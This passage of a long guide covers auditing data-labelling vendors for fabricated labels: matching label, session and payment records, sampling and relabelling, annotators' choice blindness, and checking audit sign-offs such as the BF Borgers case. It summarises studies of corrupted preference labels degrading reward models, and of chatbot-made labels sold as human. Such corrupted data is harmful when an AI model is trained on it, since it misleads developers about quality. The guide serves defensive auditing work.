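9,900 − 9,650 = 250 labels without a session

The surplus of 240 is the 340 repeated rows minus the 100 missing labels. If the vendor deletes 240 of the repeated rows, both totals will be exactly 10,000, but 100 repeated rows will remain in place of the 100 missing labels. The 250 labels without a session don't affect the totals.

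| Group | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 repeated rows | The browser sent a label twice, or the export kept both the original and the correction | The vendor padded the invoice | Submission times in the server log |
| 100 assignments without a label | The annotator skipped the item, or the transfer failed | The vendor removed labels that made its work look bad | Sessions for those assignments |
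| 250 labels without a session | The tool had an outage, or the annotator worked offline | Someone typed or generated the rows | Payments, and where the gaps cluster |

Two identical rows a few seconds apart are probably a resend. A correction is also easy to recognise if the vendor kept a proper history. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese draft standard for data annotation translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists what that history should contain: who made the original annotation, who corrected it, both versions of the content, and the time of each. A repeated identifier under a second annotator's number needs more explanation, although the vendor may have reassigned the task when the first annotator ran out of time.

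Missing labels are worth checking even though the requester isn't paying for them, because a vendor can delete labels to improve its scores. Suppose 500 of 10,000 assignments are gold items and annotators get 450 of them right, or 90%. A vendor that knows which items are gold could delete 40 of the 50 wrong answers and raise the score to 450 out of 460, or 97.8%. If 100 labels were missing in total, 40 of them would be for gold items, compared with about five if the gaps were random.

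If the session log contains a submitted choice for a missing label, someone removed or lost the label after the annotator gave it. The vendor may have removed it during ordinary quality control, since vendors are supposed to reject bad work. The contract can prevent this ambiguity by requiring the vendor to deliver rejected labels and mark them as rejected.

The 250 labels without a session deserve the most attention because they may be fabricated. They make up about 2.5% of the 9,900, so if sessions were missing at random, an annotator with 100 labels would have two or three without one. If one annotator has 80, either that person's computer failed to record the work or someone added labels in their name. If the missing sessions involve 60 annotators during the same hour, an outage is much more likely, and the company that runs the tool should be able to confirm it.

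Payment records can help distinguish these cases. If an outside payment company confirms payments for 240 of the 250 labels, a logging failure becomes the better explanation, unless the money went to accounts the vendor controls. No payments at all would be worrying. However, when annotators earn an hourly wage, payments are not tied to particular labels, so the requester can only compare paid hours with session hours.

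Matching records don't prove that the other 9,650 labels are genuine either. Someone who rents an account or copies a chatbot's choice still leaves an ordinary session record and receives ordinary pay. The requester still needs the tests for copying and model use, and should ask trusted people to relabel a sample.

### What to hold back and what to pay

In this example, the requester would keep one row for each of the 9,650 matched identifiers, leave out the 340 repeats and hold the 250 labels without sessions. If two rows for the same assignment contain different choices, the requester should hold both until it knows which one the annotator meant, so slightly fewer than 9,650 labels may be cleared for training.

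A Chinese draft rule for bought training data is stricter. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* bars a developer from using the data if the supplier cannot provide commitments about its source, quality and safety, along with supporting material. The annotation draft also voids an entire batch of annotations if more than 5% of the safety annotations break the rules.

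It also makes sense to reject a whole batch when its unmatched labels exceed a limit, because a vendor that invented some rows may have invented others more carefully. I would count only labels without a session toward that limit and deal with repeated rows separately. Labels without a session make up 2.4% of this delivery. Adding the repeated rows brings the total to 590, or 5.8%, so a 5% limit on all mismatches would void the whole delivery, even if a faulty browser caused most of the mismatches.

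The requester can apply a looser rule to payment than to training, paying promptly so that honest annotators don't wait for their money, while keeping unexplained labels out of training. A buyer can recover an overpayment from the next invoice, but removing a false label's effect from a trained model is much harder. US agencies could use what GAO calls "fast pay", paying first and checking receipt afterwards. When the guide appeared, the method covered invoices of up to $25,000 from suppliers who had a good continuing relationship with the agency and had agreed to correct any problems.

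### Why the records need different custodians

Matching is good evidence only if no one party can change all the records. The US Defense Department had this problem in the 1990s when it bought fuel for ships. An officer signed an order and swiped a card at the dock. After the fuelling, the supplier's staff typed in the quantity and price. The card reader printed a receipt, which the officer signed, and the supplier sent an electronic invoice based on the same data.

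GAO's *Payment Processing* (1999) explains that the government owned the card reader but the supplier kept it. The original plan was for the government to keep it, but the battery pack could occasionally spark, so the reader was moved to the supplier's premises for safety.

Staff of the department's inspector general objected that a supplier could change the data before sending the invoice. The payment office's software checked that the contract and card were valid, that the contract allowed the quantity, and that nobody had already approved payment for the same order. A false quantity within the contract's limits would therefore pass. The officer's signed papers went to the unit in charge of the ship, which compared them with the invoice only after payment. In a review covering five months, the inspector general found missing or inaccurate data on the order forms and receiving reports for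 about 10% of invoices. This figure measures paperwork errors rather than fraud, but such errors would make fraud harder to notice.

A requester who gets the labels, session logs and invoice from one vendor is in a weaker position than that payment office, because no officer has kept a signed copy. A script that invents 250 labels can also invent 250 sessions, and then all 9,900 identifiers will match. Suppose an honest vendor has sessions for 97% of its labels and a forger has them for 100%. A match is then 1 / 0.97, or about 1.03, times as likely from the forger as from the honest vendor, so it is no evidence that the label is genuine. The files may still reveal careless forgery, such as one account submitting labels on two items in the same second.

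The American audit standard AS 1105 deals with a similar problem. It treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Companies often give auditors records that they received from someone else, such as a bank. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must evaluate whether such electronic records are reliable (PCAOB, 2025). They must find out where the records came from and how the company handled them, and either test whether the company changed the records or test its controls over them.

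These rules cover financial audits, but the same reasoning applies to a session log that a vendor forwards from a separate tool company. The requester should ask the tool company directly for a copy.

It is better still for the requester to run the tool. Silva notes that Microsoft has for years hosted a crowdsourcing platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, which connects directly to vendors such as Appen. This can give the requester its own session log. A cheaper option is to keep the prompts and answers on the requester's server and load them into the vendor's tool when an annotator opens an assignment, so that the server records each opening. A vendor could write a script to open the items, but the script would have to run at believable times during the supposed work, because the vendor couldn't add openings afterwards.

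A requester with its own assignment list and session log hardly needs the vendor's invoice. GAO's *Title 7* (1995) concluded that US agencies could pay without an invoice if they matched what they received with the order and prevented duplicate and early payments. A requester could similarly pay a labelling vendor once for each matched assignment.

Companies with different names may not be independent. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and Silva counts at least nine other data-work companies with investments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Some vendors also depend on a single client for as much as 48% of their revenue. Custodians with shared owners or a shared interest in finishing on time may have little reason to report each other's mistakes. The same problem can arise inside the requester, so the team that wants to start training shouldn't be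 the only one able to edit the assignment list.

### Subcontractors, offline work and privacy

If a vendor subcontracts 3,000 assignments and the subcontractor renumbers them, the requester needs a table linking the two sets of numbers. Whoever holds that table can hide a repeated label by giving it an unused number. The contract should therefore require that the annotator's screen show the original identifier and that the subcontractor send its logs directly to the requester. Outsiders can check much less, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, according to Silva.

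When annotators work offline, the session record appears only after their device reconnects. The device's clock may be wrong, and its owner can change it, so the requester should store both the device's time and the time the server received the upload. The server should also have a record of the annotator downloading the items beforehand. The work could only have happened between the download and the upload, though these records don't show exactly when.

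Privacy limits what a requester can reasonably collect about annotators, but matching doesn't require names or bank details. A random worker number is enough, as long as the vendor or payment company keeps the list linking numbers to people. The payment company can then confirm that worker 1482 received money for 37 labels without saying who the worker is. A hash of an email address is a poor substitute, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches.

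Using a new worker number for every project prevents the requester from tracking someone across unrelated work, but it also hides a person who sells the same labels through two vendors. Deleting old session logs protects annotators too, but labels matched afterwards will appear to lack sessions. The requester should match labels to sessions before the deletion date and keep the result for each identifier.

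### What labelling rules require

There is little public evidence that AI developers carry out a full match of this kind. Silva reports that Amazon screens the labelling vendors in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity, technology controls and employee confidentiality agreements. This screening can identify a badly run company, but it doesn't test whether the labels in a delivery correspond to recorded work sessions.

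The Chinese drafts are more specific about records. The April 2024 draft that CSET translated requires whoever organises the annotation to use tools that log user operations in enough detail to trace how the data were processed. It also requires a record of every verification, with the reviewer, time, result and any problems, and prohibits one person from holding several roles in the same task. China issued a final version in April 2025, but CSET had not seen a public copy of its full text when it published the translation that October.

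Requesters and outside assessors can use the national draft when they inspect or accept labels. CECC's *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a draft guide to compliance in data annotation, is meant for the same two groups. However, the inspection test in the national draft is less demanding than the record-keeping rules. The inspector checks whether the platform recorded user operations and whether the review records exist, but doesn't have to match each label with a session. A vendor with complete logs could pass even if 250 of its labels don't appear in them. The vendor also keeps most of the records, so most of the evidence the inspector examines comes from one source.

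### Dataset manifests

Labels the requester has held back can still get into training by accident, for example if an engineer loads an older copy of the file. A dataset manifest lists exactly what a training run used. For labels, it should contain the dataset version, a hash of each file, the assignment identifiers behind each row, and the filters applied before training. The training log should record the manifest's hash.

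In the worked ledger, the requester cleared 9,650 labels. If the manifest lists 9,900 identifiers, the requester can compare it with the hold list to see whether the extra 250 are the labels without a session. If an investigation finds months later that a vendor invented a batch, the requester can also search its manifests for every model trained on that batch.

Nvidia averaged three labels into one grade for each comparison in its preference dataset. A manifest for such data should list the identifiers of the three labels behind each grade and of any labels that were filtered out. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether a missing label was filtered out or never arrived.

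A common format already exists for some of this. MLCommons (2026), an industry group, announced version 1.1 of Croissant, a format for describing machine learning datasets that can now record how a dataset, file or individual record was derived and which people or software were responsible. It uses a web standard that links things (such as a label), activities (such as averaging) and agents (such as an annotator or a program). A requester could therefore store the path from an assignment to a training row in a form that other companies' software can read.

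According to MLCommons, 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata, but many of those probably have only a general description, since tracing individual records is a new option that somebody has to fill in. A rival effort by the standards body OASIS may be too coarse for labels. OASIS set up a committee to develop consistent tags "down to database, table, and column levels", according to its *Call for Participation*. A tag on a column could show which vendor supplied the preferences, but not which assignment produced a particular row. The committee's draft was open for public comment until 12 June 2026, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

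Like session logs, manifests are kept by the requester, who can rewrite them without detection after a bad batch comes to light unless someone else holds a copy of the manifest's hash from the day training began. An entry that names an annotator is also only as reliable as the record it came from, so a manifest can correctly link a training row to a fabricated label.

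## Relabelling a sample, asking the annotator and testing the trained model

Even when the assignment, session and payment records agree, a requester can have trusted people relabel a sample, ask the annotators about their work, and test the model trained on the labels for damage.

### How many labels to check

Suppose a share f of the labels is false and the requester draws n of them at random. Each label is genuine with probability 1 − f, so the whole sample is genuine with probability (1 − f)^n. To be confident with probability c of drawing at least one false label, the requester needs that figure to be no more than 1 − c. Solving for n gives

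n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

If 1% of labels are false, the requester needs to check 299 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one false label (n = 298.1, rounded up). This assumes that the checks catch every false label in the sample. If they catch only half, the effective share of false labels falls to 0.5% and the requester needs 598 checks. The size of the dataset hardly affects these numbers unless the sample is a large part of it.

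If 299 perfect checks find no false labels, the requester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are false. A dataset of a million labels could still contain almost 10,000 false ones.

### Sampling by annotator and batch

False labels often come in clusters, because someone who invents one has little reason to stop. For example, if 1,000 annotators give 100 labels each and ten of them invent all of theirs, 1% of the labels are false. A random sample of 299 labels will probably include a false one, but on average it will contain work from only two or three of the ten cheats. Checking every label from three randomly chosen annotators takes about the same effort and has only a 3% chance of including a cheat. Checking one label from each of the 1,000 annotators would expose all ten, provided the check never misses a false label. If the cheats invent only half of their labels, checking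 five labels from each annotator would expose any given cheat about 97% of the time.

Similarly, a vendor that is behind schedule may invent labels only in its last delivery, and 299 checks on the first delivery would find none of them. It makes sense to check some labels from every annotator and every batch, then check much more of an annotator's work in any batch where one of their labels turns out to be false.

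Survey organisations have long used this kind of sampling for re-interviews, in which someone contacts a respondent again to check that the first interview took place. *Using Statistical Models for Sample Design of a Reinterview Program* (Li, Brick and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure for the Current Population Survey, the monthly American survey of employment. The US Census Bureau first samples interviewers, selecting each one between one and four times in 15 months. It then picks five cases from each inexperienced interviewer and eight from each experienced one.

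Between January 2004 and June 2006, about 45,000 random re-interviews led to only 43 confirmed falsifications, or 0.09%. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding even one requires more than 3,000 re-interviews. Li and colleagues therefore built a model that used details such as the interview's length and date to predict which cases were likely to be false. Using it to choose cases would have found about 1.4 to 2.1 times as many known falsifications with the same number of re-interviews. They also recommend keeping a quarter of the sample for cases the model rates as low-risk, because otherwise nobody would notice if falsifiers changed their methods.

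Falsified work may cluster by person less than it seems to. Li and colleagues cite an earlier Census Bureau study of 205 confirmed cases, which found very little correlation between falsified cases from the same interviewer, though they call some of its results tenuous. Someone who fakes only an occasional label would be hard to find with either kind of sampling.

### Relabelling

The sampling formula also assumes that a check never flags a genuine label as false, but relabelling often does. If honest annotators agree 73% of the time, a trusted person will disagree with 27% of honest labels and 50% of random ones. A disagreement is therefore only about 1.9 times as likely for a random label as for an honest one. In a sample of 598 labels, six of them random, the trusted person would disagree with about three of the random labels and about 160 of the honest ones.

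Many relabelled items from the same annotator are much more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that the requester wants to separate an agreement rate of 0.73 from one of 0.50, with a 5% chance of error on each side. In a normal distribution, 5% lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the number of items is

n = [1.645 × (√(0.50 × 0.50) + √(0.73 × 0.27)) / (0.73 − 0.50)]² ≈ 46

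The pass mark is 29 matches out of 46. An honest annotator averages about 34 matches and fails about 5% of the time, while someone who clicks at random averages 23 and passes about 5% of the time.

Relabelling 46 items for each of 1,000 annotators would require 46,000 new labels, so most requesters would have to limit the test to annotators who already look suspicious. The test needs fewer items if they are easier. If honest people agree on 85% of them, 18 items and a pass mark of 13 give the same error rates.

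Pooling everyone's labels doesn't work nearly as well. If a tenth of a batch is random, its overall agreement rate falls only from 73% to 70.7%, and detecting that takes about 4,100 relabelled items. The requester would also need to know the honest rate very precisely, and it varies by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts. An honest annotator who mostly judged writing about art could fail a test whose pass mark was set for law.

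Labels from a good language model will usually pass the 46-item test. In *TaP*, models agreed with human annotators on close to 80% of items, and on as many as 90%, at least about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. With 80% agreement, a model's labels would pass the test more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for an honest annotator with 73% agreement. To look for these labels, the requester needs something like the conditioned agreement score.

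Asking the same annotator to label a sample again might help, because models can be more consistent than people. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, then repeat the work months later. The reader placed the boundaries in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Three families of language models didn't consistently show this pattern. Shvets proposes treating "human" labels that are as stable as the segment boundaries as a sign of contamination. This is only a suggestion because the study had a single reader, and preference labels have no boundaries to compare them with.

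### Asking annotators what they chose

One way to check a label is to show the annotator the answer they supposedly preferred and ask whether they chose it. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that a "yes" would be very weak evidence that they did.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The participants chose the better answer in each pair. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed them a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice in writing. In four of those ten cases, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice such a swap.

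Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. The page showing the swapped answer appeared less than a second after the choice. One participant preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

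The undetected swaps are more accurately called "unreported" than "unnoticed", because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly mentioned it. In 69 of the 200 justifications, participants described the answer they had originally chosen, so they evidently remembered something about it. Another 42 described the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to match to either. Nine people who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have taken it for a fault in the website.

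Some participants may also have paid little attention, and someone who hardly read the answers wouldn't notice a swap. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance. Professional annotators might do better, but a confirmation interview would probably come days or weeks after the work, when they would remember less.

If annotators accept 91% of wrong records, a "yes" is at most about 1.1 times as likely for a correct record as for a wrong one. A clear objection deserves more attention, but Wu doesn't report how often people objected to answers they had actually chosen.

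An interviewer can avoid the problem by asking the annotator to judge the pair again without seeing the recorded choice, which makes the interview another relabelling test. The interviewer can also ask about things the person who did the work should know, such as which weeks they worked on the project, what the screen looked like and how they were paid.

### What survey re-interviews ask

Survey re-interviews already focus on whether the work took place. They check that the interviewer visited the right address, held the interview, asked all the questions and followed procedure, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Data Falsification Task Force Report* (2022). Survey organisations recontact roughly 5% to 15% of the original sample, and the Census Bureau aims to do so within two weeks.

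People also misreport whether they took part in something. AAPOR cites a 1969 study in which 14 of 100 people who had never been interviewed said they had been. That error rate is still much lower than in Wu's experiment. If 90% of people who did the work remember it (an invented figure), a "yes" is about six times as likely from them as from people who didn't do it. An interviewer could measure the error rate by also asking about a few projects the annotator never had access to.

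The comparison with surveys works best when the vendor is the suspect. A survey respondent saw the interviewer's work and usually has no reason to lie about it. An annotator whose name a vendor attached to invented labels is in a similar position. But an annotator who clicked at random or rented out an account has a reason to lie, and will presumably say that everything was in order.

The requester should also contact the annotators directly. AAPOR warns that a supervisor who conducts re-interviews can hide falsification, and many survey organisations run them from a central office instead. A vendor that chooses which annotators the requester may talk to could also hide falsification.

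Re-interviews catch more falsification when they follow up on suspicious patterns. AAPOR describes a Census Bureau trial in which 1,706 random checks identified one interviewer who falsified data, while 1,737 checks of interviewers whose work looked unusual identified ten. For the 2020 census, the bureau analysed every census taker's work for unusual patterns and re-interviewed cases that suggested a problem (Census Bureau, 2020).

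A suspicion raised by a re-interview still needs investigating. AAPOR reports that re-interviews in the 1980s confirmed 83% of suspected falsifications. In Li and colleagues' later data, supervisors confirmed only 41 of 319 suspected cases and cleared 139, with the rest unresolved. The two studies may have counted suspicions at different stages, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how many suspicions about annotators would be confirmed. Follow-up also doesn't always happen. OIG, the inspector general's office that audits the Census Bureau, found that the bureau had missed its own re-interview targets on surveys it runs for other agencies and hadn't investigated discrepancies for falsification.

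### Training reward models on corrupted labels

If false labels visibly damaged a reward model, the requester could test the model instead of the people. Wu also measured the effect of false labels by reversing a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF and training reward models on the result. The models had either 86 million or two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Wu trained each size several times from different random starting points and tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels.

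As Wu reversed more labels, the reward signal (the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers) shrank steadily. It halved at 16.3% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, changed much less.

| Labels reversed | Equivalent share of random clicks | Calculated score gap for a pair where 73% prefer A | Fall in test accuracy (smaller model) |
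|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 40% | 0.57 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 0.37 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 100% | 0 | 17.4 points |

In the second column, a random click counts as half as harmful as a reversed label because it matches the honest choice half the time. By this estimate, if people clicking at random supplied a fifth of the labels, they would reduce the model's accuracy by about one point.

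The third column follows from the formula that links scores to preferences. If 73% of honest annotators prefer answer A, the score gap should be ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. Reversing 30% of the labels leaves 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3, or 59.2%, in favour of A, and the gap falls to 0.37. Answer A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on that order. Random errors don't change the order until they reach half of the labels, although with limited data some close pairs will switch order earlier.

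Wu's summary describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which is fair at 10% but not at 30% or 50%. At 50%, the smaller model does no better than chance. But a requester who sees only one model can't easily notice a loss of 4.5 points, because they don't know what it would have scored with clean labels, and honest disagreement and hard prompts also lower accuracy.

The damage also affects how well the reward models choose between answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the corrupted reward models pick the best one for each prompt. A model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The improvement over a random pick shrank as the corruption increased, and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

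Labelling errors do more harm on close pairs, where the score gap is small, than on pairs with a large gap. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Annotators who skim make most of their errors on close pairs, so the average error rate may understate the harm.

Wu's test labels were unaltered, but normal accuracy is even less reassuring if the same vendor supplies both the training and test labels. If annotators always pick the longer answer in both sets, the model will learn to prefer length and score very well on the test. Labels secretly made by a chatbot could also raise accuracy, since they tend to be more consistent than human ones. The requester needs a test set labelled by people it trusts, and preferably a second model trained on trusted labels for comparison.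 With a clean model available, Wu's statistical test detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and 20% corruption in all of them.

Both of Wu's models are small. Developers typically use reward models with seven billion parameters or more, which may tolerate more corruption or make it harder to detect. A real case gives some support to the general point. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, affected which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by reading the data months after the dataset's release.

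### Tracing and filtering bad labels

Newer methods try to trace a model's errors back to particular labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how the error on a small trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence of label i = −∇L_trustedᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

Here the gradient ∇ℓ_i describes how the model's error on label i changes with its parameters, and ∇L_trusted is the same for the trusted set. H describes the curvature of the training error and converts the label's gradient into an estimated change in the parameters. A positive influence means giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set.

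Min and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's original labels, using a trusted set in which the better answers were short. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful labels wrong, 38 correct and 15 a tie. Of 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong. The method is therefore useful for choosing which labels to recheck, but a label it picks out may be correct, and a wrong label may be an honest mistake. As few as 50 trusted examples were enough in their tests, but a trusted set from a different dataset worked much less well.

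Tracing methods also need a simpler baseline for comparison. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a known behaviour in a small language model during reinforcement learning and tried to find the training steps responsible. In two of three runs, ranking the steps by gradient size alone did at least as well as the best method that targeted the behaviour. The experiment didn't involve preference labels, but a large influence score could similarly reflect an unusual item more than a bad label.

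Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, adjust the weight of every label during repeated training runs so that the final model does better on a trusted set. They mixed ordinary human preferences with up to 10,000 examples that Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Using 3,000 trusted comparisons, the method lowered the weights of the flagged examples and undid the harm they caused in almost all cases.

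An honest label on an irrelevant subject can get a low weight, so a low weight doesn't identify a fake. Model-made labels can also get high weights. When Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the weighted mixture produced a better reward model than the human labels alone. The method could therefore easily give high weights to a chatbot's labels that a vendor had sold as human.

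Other methods score the annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated reliability scores between 0.479 and 0.699 for annotators in *HelpSteer2*. On another dataset it found some scores below 0.4, mainly among people who had given too few labels for a stable estimate. Removing the lowest scorers from that dataset would mostly have excluded people because they had labelled little.

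Filtering can make a model worse. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most reliable method removed a label if most of six existing reward models disagreed with it, and it raised the trained model's average score on all four datasets. Reversing the same labels instead of removing them cut the average score on one safety dataset from 6.3 to 3.2. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had more success with reversal. Its filter combined two reward models, and people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels, compared with 57% when one of the weaker reward models was used alone. Reversal seems safe only after people have checked a sample of the results.

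These filters, like scores based on agreement between annotators, can favour a chatbot's labels over unusual honest ones. An investigator therefore needs the original file as well as the filtered one, because the deleted rows may include evidence of fraud and honest labels that contradict the fraudulent ones.

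## Testing whether an audit sign-off reflects a real review

A requester can sample thousands of labels, but an audit or a model release produces only a handful of sign-offs, so an investigator has to examine each one closely. Six checks are useful: whether the evidence cited in the sign-off exists, whether it predates the conclusion, whether the reviewer had time to do the work, whether the reviewer was present and authorised, whether the findings vary with the facts, and whether the wording is specific where it should be. It makes sense to do them in this order because a missing test result is much harder to explain away than a stock sentence.

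### The BF Borgers case

The best precedent comes from financial auditing. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings dated from January 2021 to June 2023.

According to the SEC (2024), the firm's staff copied working papers (the auditors' record of what they tested and found) from earlier audits of the same clients, changed the dates, and presented the copies as records of the current audit. The papers regularly described planning meetings that never took place. They also falsely stated that Borgers and a second reviewer had reviewed and approved the work.

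The SEC examined filings by 369 clients and found that at least 75% of them relied on audits or reviews that broke professional standards. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban on practising as accountants before the SEC. No court tested the evidence at trial, but a regulator's formal findings are much more credible than an anonymous accusation.

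### Does the evidence exist, and did it come first?

Suppose a reviewer at an AI developer signs off a model's cyberattack tests at 16:02 on 14 May. The sign-off cites test run 318, a 60-page report and a review meeting on 12 May. An investigator should look for records of all three in the systems where those records would have been created, not in the folder attached to the sign-off. The test server should have a record of run 318, and the calendar or video-call system should have a record of the meeting.

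A missing record doesn't always mean that a meeting never happened. Three people may have met in a corridor, or the company may delete call logs after 90 days. But a meeting usually leaves other traces, such as a message about its time or a follow-up task. If there are minutes for ten meetings and none of the meetings appear on anyone's calendar, corridor conversations are no longer a good explanation.

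The investigator also has to check that the evidence is for the model that was released. Run 318 may be a real test of an earlier version. Comparing a hash of the model file recorded with the test to one recorded at release would show whether the two files are the same.

The investigator should next put the events in order. If run 318 finished on 13 May and the report's edit history shows the sentence "the model stayed below the danger threshold" on 10 May, someone wrote the conclusion before the result existed. This can be honest, because people often draft a report with the result they expect and correct it later. The investigator should check whether anyone returned to the sentence after 13 May, and whether the same people have ever changed a result they had drafted in advance.

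Copied working papers are a version of the same problem, because the evidence is real but belongs to another year. The law firm Debevoise (2024) quotes the term "rolled forward" for what Borgers's staff did. Honest auditors also start from last year's file, so a resemblance proves little. A reviewer can learn more by ignoring the dates and comparing facts that should have changed, such as a bank balance or the name of the finance director. If the balance is the same to the cent in both years, either nobody looked at the bank statement or the account was dormant, and the bank can confirm whether it was dormant.

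### Could the reviewer have done the work in the time?

As with labels, an investigator can compare the time available with the time the work requires. A 60-page report with 400 words a page has 24,000 words, which take 100 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the reviewer in the example received the report at 15:40, she signed it 22 minutes later. She may have read a draft the week before, or the company may have asked her to check only the summary. The investigator can look for evidence of either in the access log for earlier drafts and in her written instructions.

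Total workload is harder to explain than one quick signature. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) describes Borgers as his firm's only audit partner. The filings cover 30 months, or roughly 625 working days, so 1,500 filings come to

1,500 / 625 = 2.4 filings per working day

Some filings need far more work than others. Of at least 1,625 filings and disclosures for which the audit firm had no second reviewer, 336 were annual company filings and 1,039 were quarterly ones, according to a partial breakdown by Securities Lawyer 101, a law firm's blog. Suppose a partner needs 20 hours to supervise an annual audit and four hours for a quarterly review. These hours are assumptions, not figures from the case.

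336 × 20 + 1,039 × 4 = 10,876 hours

A partner who worked eight hours a day on nothing else would have had 5,000 hours. The true load was probably somewhat smaller, because more than one filing can include the same audit, and a tiny company with few transactions takes less time to audit. An outsider could have done this calculation years before the SEC brought its case, using only public filings and the number of partners. The result gives a good reason to ask for the working papers, though it can't show which audits were false.

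### Was the reviewer present and authorised?

Attendance records sometimes contradict a signature. In another invented example, a supervisor at a drug factory signs at 22:40 that he watched someone weigh the ingredients for a batch, but the gate log shows that he left at 18:05. The gate log is good evidence because the security office keeps it and the production staff can't edit it. He may have come back through another door, or the clock on the weighing system may be wrong. If other people's entries on the same system fit the gate log, the clock is not the problem. Innocent explanations would be much less likely if he had signed on nine days when he was on leave.

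Many reviewers work from home, so there may be no building entry records to check. Login records, leave calendars and travel bookings can be used instead, but login records can't confirm who was using an account. According to Securities Lawyer 101, Borgers gave one staff member at his firm several usernames, and that person used them to sign as the staff auditor, the partner and the second reviewer. The three sign-offs on a work paper appeared within seconds of one another.

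Three sign-offs close together can be innocent, because people who have each finished their review may wait and sign together at the end of a meeting. In that case, the audit software should show three sessions on three devices, along with earlier work by each person, such as comments or opened files. Three usernames that log in one after the other from one computer, on hundreds of papers, are very hard to explain this way.

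A signer who was present may still have lacked the authority to approve. An American audit firm may not issue an audit report until an engagement quality reviewer, an experienced auditor who did not run the audit, has approved it. If the person who signs in that role is unqualified or also ran the audit, the required check has not been done. The investigator should compare the name with the list of people who could approve at the time of the sign-off, since someone may have gained or lost that authority later.

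### Do the findings vary, and is the wording specific?

The last two checks require comparing several sign-offs. If one reviewer has approved 60 test reports and never recorded an open problem, the reports may all have been excellent, or the teams may have fixed every problem before submitting them. Earlier drafts would show those fixes. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, recommends asking whether findings make sense and says that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should invite scrutiny.

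To find copied wording, an investigator can run the same near-duplicate search used on annotators' justifications, but only on the passages that describe what the reviewer saw. If a review of a new model discusses a built-in web browser that only the old model has, that is strong evidence that someone copied the review.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The 2026 dispute over the compliance company Delve depends mostly on the last two checks. It concerns SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) reports, which companies use to show customers that they protect data. In each report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's security measures, or controls, following rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An AI developer might ask a labelling vendor for a SOC 2 report before sending it confidential prompts.

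A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked during an observation period, typically several months, so an auditor can't properly reach the report's conclusions before that period ends.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) describes who normally writes each part of an audit report. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of the main accuser of the company Delve, who claims to work for a former client, so this is one side's account. The auditor writes the opinion in section 1. The company being audited provides a signed statement that the report is accurate (section 2) and a description of its systems (section 3). Section 4 lists the company's controls, but the tests and their results must come from the auditor. The company can add comments in section 5.

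### The allegations against Delve

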